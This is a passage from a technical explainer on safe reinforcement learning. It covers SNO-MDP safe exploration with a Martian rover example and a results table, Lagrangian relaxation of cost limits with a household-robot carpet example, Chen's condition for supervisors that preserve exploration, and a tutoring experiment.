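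Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, needs two main assumptions. The agent must start in a set of states that it knows to be safe, and the safety value must not change faster than a known rate $L$ per unit of distance. The agent measures safety with some noise and uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at unvisited places along with a margin of error. If $l_t(s')$ is the lowest plausible safety value at a state $s'$ in the known safe region, a state $s$ at distance $d(s,s')$ also counts as safe when

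$$l_t(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h.$$

Suppose a rover must avoid slopes above 25 degrees and has measured a slope of at most 15 degrees where it stands. If the slope changes by at most 2 degrees per metre, everything within 5 metres is safe. The rover can move to the edge of that area, measure again, and extend the safe area. It enters a new state only if it can also get back to the area already established as safe.

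In the first phase of SNO-MDP, the agent visits the safe states whose measurements could enlarge the safe region, starting with those where the safety value is most uncertain. In the second phase, it stays inside that region and learns to maximise reward.

Mapping the whole safe region wastes time if the extra states aren't worth visiting, so Wachi and Sui add a test for stopping early. The agent plans as if every state that might be safe is safe, using the highest plausible reward for states not yet confirmed safe and the lowest for confirmed ones. If the best plan still stays inside the confirmed region, the agent has no reason to expand it. A more practical version also accounts for each state's probability of being safe, but loses the guarantee of near-optimal reward. Neither version makes the agent less safe.

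Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and ends up with a nearly optimal policy. "Optimal" here means the best policy within the region that the agent can reach and confirm safely from its starting point. If a safe, rewarding plateau lies beyond a strip of steep ground, the agent may never reach it, and its policy can still qualify as nearly optimal. Halving the tolerated error in the safety estimates multiplies the required number of steps by at least four.

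In a simulation based on Martian terrain, with a 40-by-30 grid and a limit of 25 degrees, the agents collected the following shares of the reward available to an agent that knew the safety values and rewards in advance.

| Method | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| SNO-MDP, practical early stopping | 0.81 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP, early stopping | 0.78 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP, full exploration first | 0.49 | 0 |
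| Earlier method that balances safety and reward | 0.59 | 0 |
| Earlier method that only expands the safe region | 0.34 | 0 |

No method took an unsafe action, so the methods differed only in how much reward they gave up. Exploring the whole region first reduced the reward by about half, and early stopping recovered most of the loss. Some of the remaining gap comes from having to learn the rewards as well as the safety values. The experiments used a fixed safety margin of about 1.4 standard deviations instead of the growing margin in the theorem, so the proof doesn't directly cover these results.

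The household robot can't use this approach, just as it couldn't use Sridharan and Yoo's, because it can't infer from being allowed on the tiles whether it is allowed on the carpet. More recent work still requires a known safe start. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) guarantees safety in every episode only if the agent already knows a policy that stays strictly within the limits, such as doing nothing.

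### Relaxing a rule that costs too much

A designer might instead loosen a rule when obeying it turns out to be expensive. For limits on accumulated cost, training with an automatically adjusted penalty already measures that expense. Leaving out discounting, the problem in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \left[V(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_c(\pi) - \kappa\right)\right],$$

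where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ above the limit $\kappa$. At the solution, $\lambda$ is the return that each extra unit of permitted cost would add. For the robot, which earns $8 + 2\kappa$ if it may cross the carpet in a fraction $\kappa$ of episodes, $\lambda$ is 2.

The designer then has to decide how much harm loosening the limit would do. Suppose that raising it by $u$ does harm worth $10u^2$ points per episode, because a few extra crossings barely mark the carpet but many wear it out. The best increase maximises $2u - 10u^2$, which gives $u = 0.1$ and raises the limit from 0.25 to 0.35. Return then rises by 0.2 and harm by 0.1. In general, the designer should loosen the limit until a further small increase would add as much harm as return.

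A small relaxation sometimes does no harm. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) notes that many practical settings allow some violations in exchange for reward, for example because the limit includes a safety margin. If the carpet can take crossings in 35% of episodes and the owner set the limit at 25% to be careful, the increase above uses up the margin without damaging the carpet, but a second increase of the same size would damage it.

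The multiplier alone can't justify loosening a rule. A high value means that the rule greatly reduces return, but a correct safety requirement can reduce return as much as a mistaken one. An agent that relaxed whichever rules reduced its return the most would repeat the error of choosing a safety requirement by return. The owner or designer has to supply the estimate of harm, and for a hard requirement no increase in harm is acceptable.

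### Keeping the best policy within reach

If a restriction applies only during training, the agent may be able to obey it and still learn the best unrestricted policy. Many learning algorithms are guaranteed to find that policy only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Chen points out that most methods ban an action in a given state on every visit, so the agent never learns what the action is worth there.

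The supervisor can instead make a ban depend on how the agent reached the state. For example, if a wheeled robot has a faulty motor and is more likely to break down when it turns right twice in a row, the supervisor disables the right turn only when the previous action was a right turn.

Let $\mathcal L$ be the set of action sequences that the rule permits. Chen proves that the agent can still try everything if and only if, for every non-goal state $s$ and every action $a$, some sequence in $\mathcal L$ leads to $s$ and can be extended by $a$ without leaving $\mathcal L$.

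He illustrates the condition on a 4-by-4 grid, where the agent starts in the top left corner. Under a ban on two consecutive moves right, an agent that has just moved right from the start can't do so again. But it can reach the same square by going down, right and up, and then move right. The agent can still try every action from every square at some point in training, so the rule meets the condition. A second rule allows a move right only immediately after a move down. No downward move ends in the top row, so the agent can never try moving right there, and the rule fails the condition.

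Building the supervisor requires no knowledge of the environment, but the condition can be checked in advance only if the environment has no randomness and a complete model of it is available. Even when the condition is met, learning can be slow, because the agent may have to take long detours to try some actions.

The result has limited use for safety requirements. The agent learns the policy that is best without the rule, so it may break the rule once the supervisor is gone. And if the owner forbids the carpet regardless of how the robot reaches it, no permitted sequence includes it. CSRL handles policy restrictions differently, dropping a learner only while one with a looser rule remains.

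### The tightest chart in the tutoring experiment

Training takes longer when a policy restriction forbids too little, and the final return is lower when it forbids too much. In the 2021 tutoring results, for example, the learner under the tightest chart settled well below the best return. Mu and colleagues show this shortfall in a learning curve but don't give its numerical value.

The shortfall may come from how the simulator works. Once the program picks a problem, the pupil keeps working on it until they master it, run out of time or have spent ten steps on it. If the chart puts a hard problem before many others, the pupil can therefore spend a tenth of the 100-step episode on that one prerequisite, even if they could have mastered several of the later problems without it.

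A rule that is too tight can still be the better choice for a short training run. In the earlier example, the slow learner under C0 averages 4 for 200 episodes and 10 after that, so its total return catches up with the C1 learner's only after 600 episodes. A robot that will make fewer than 600 trips collects more return under C1, even though C1 forbids the best route.
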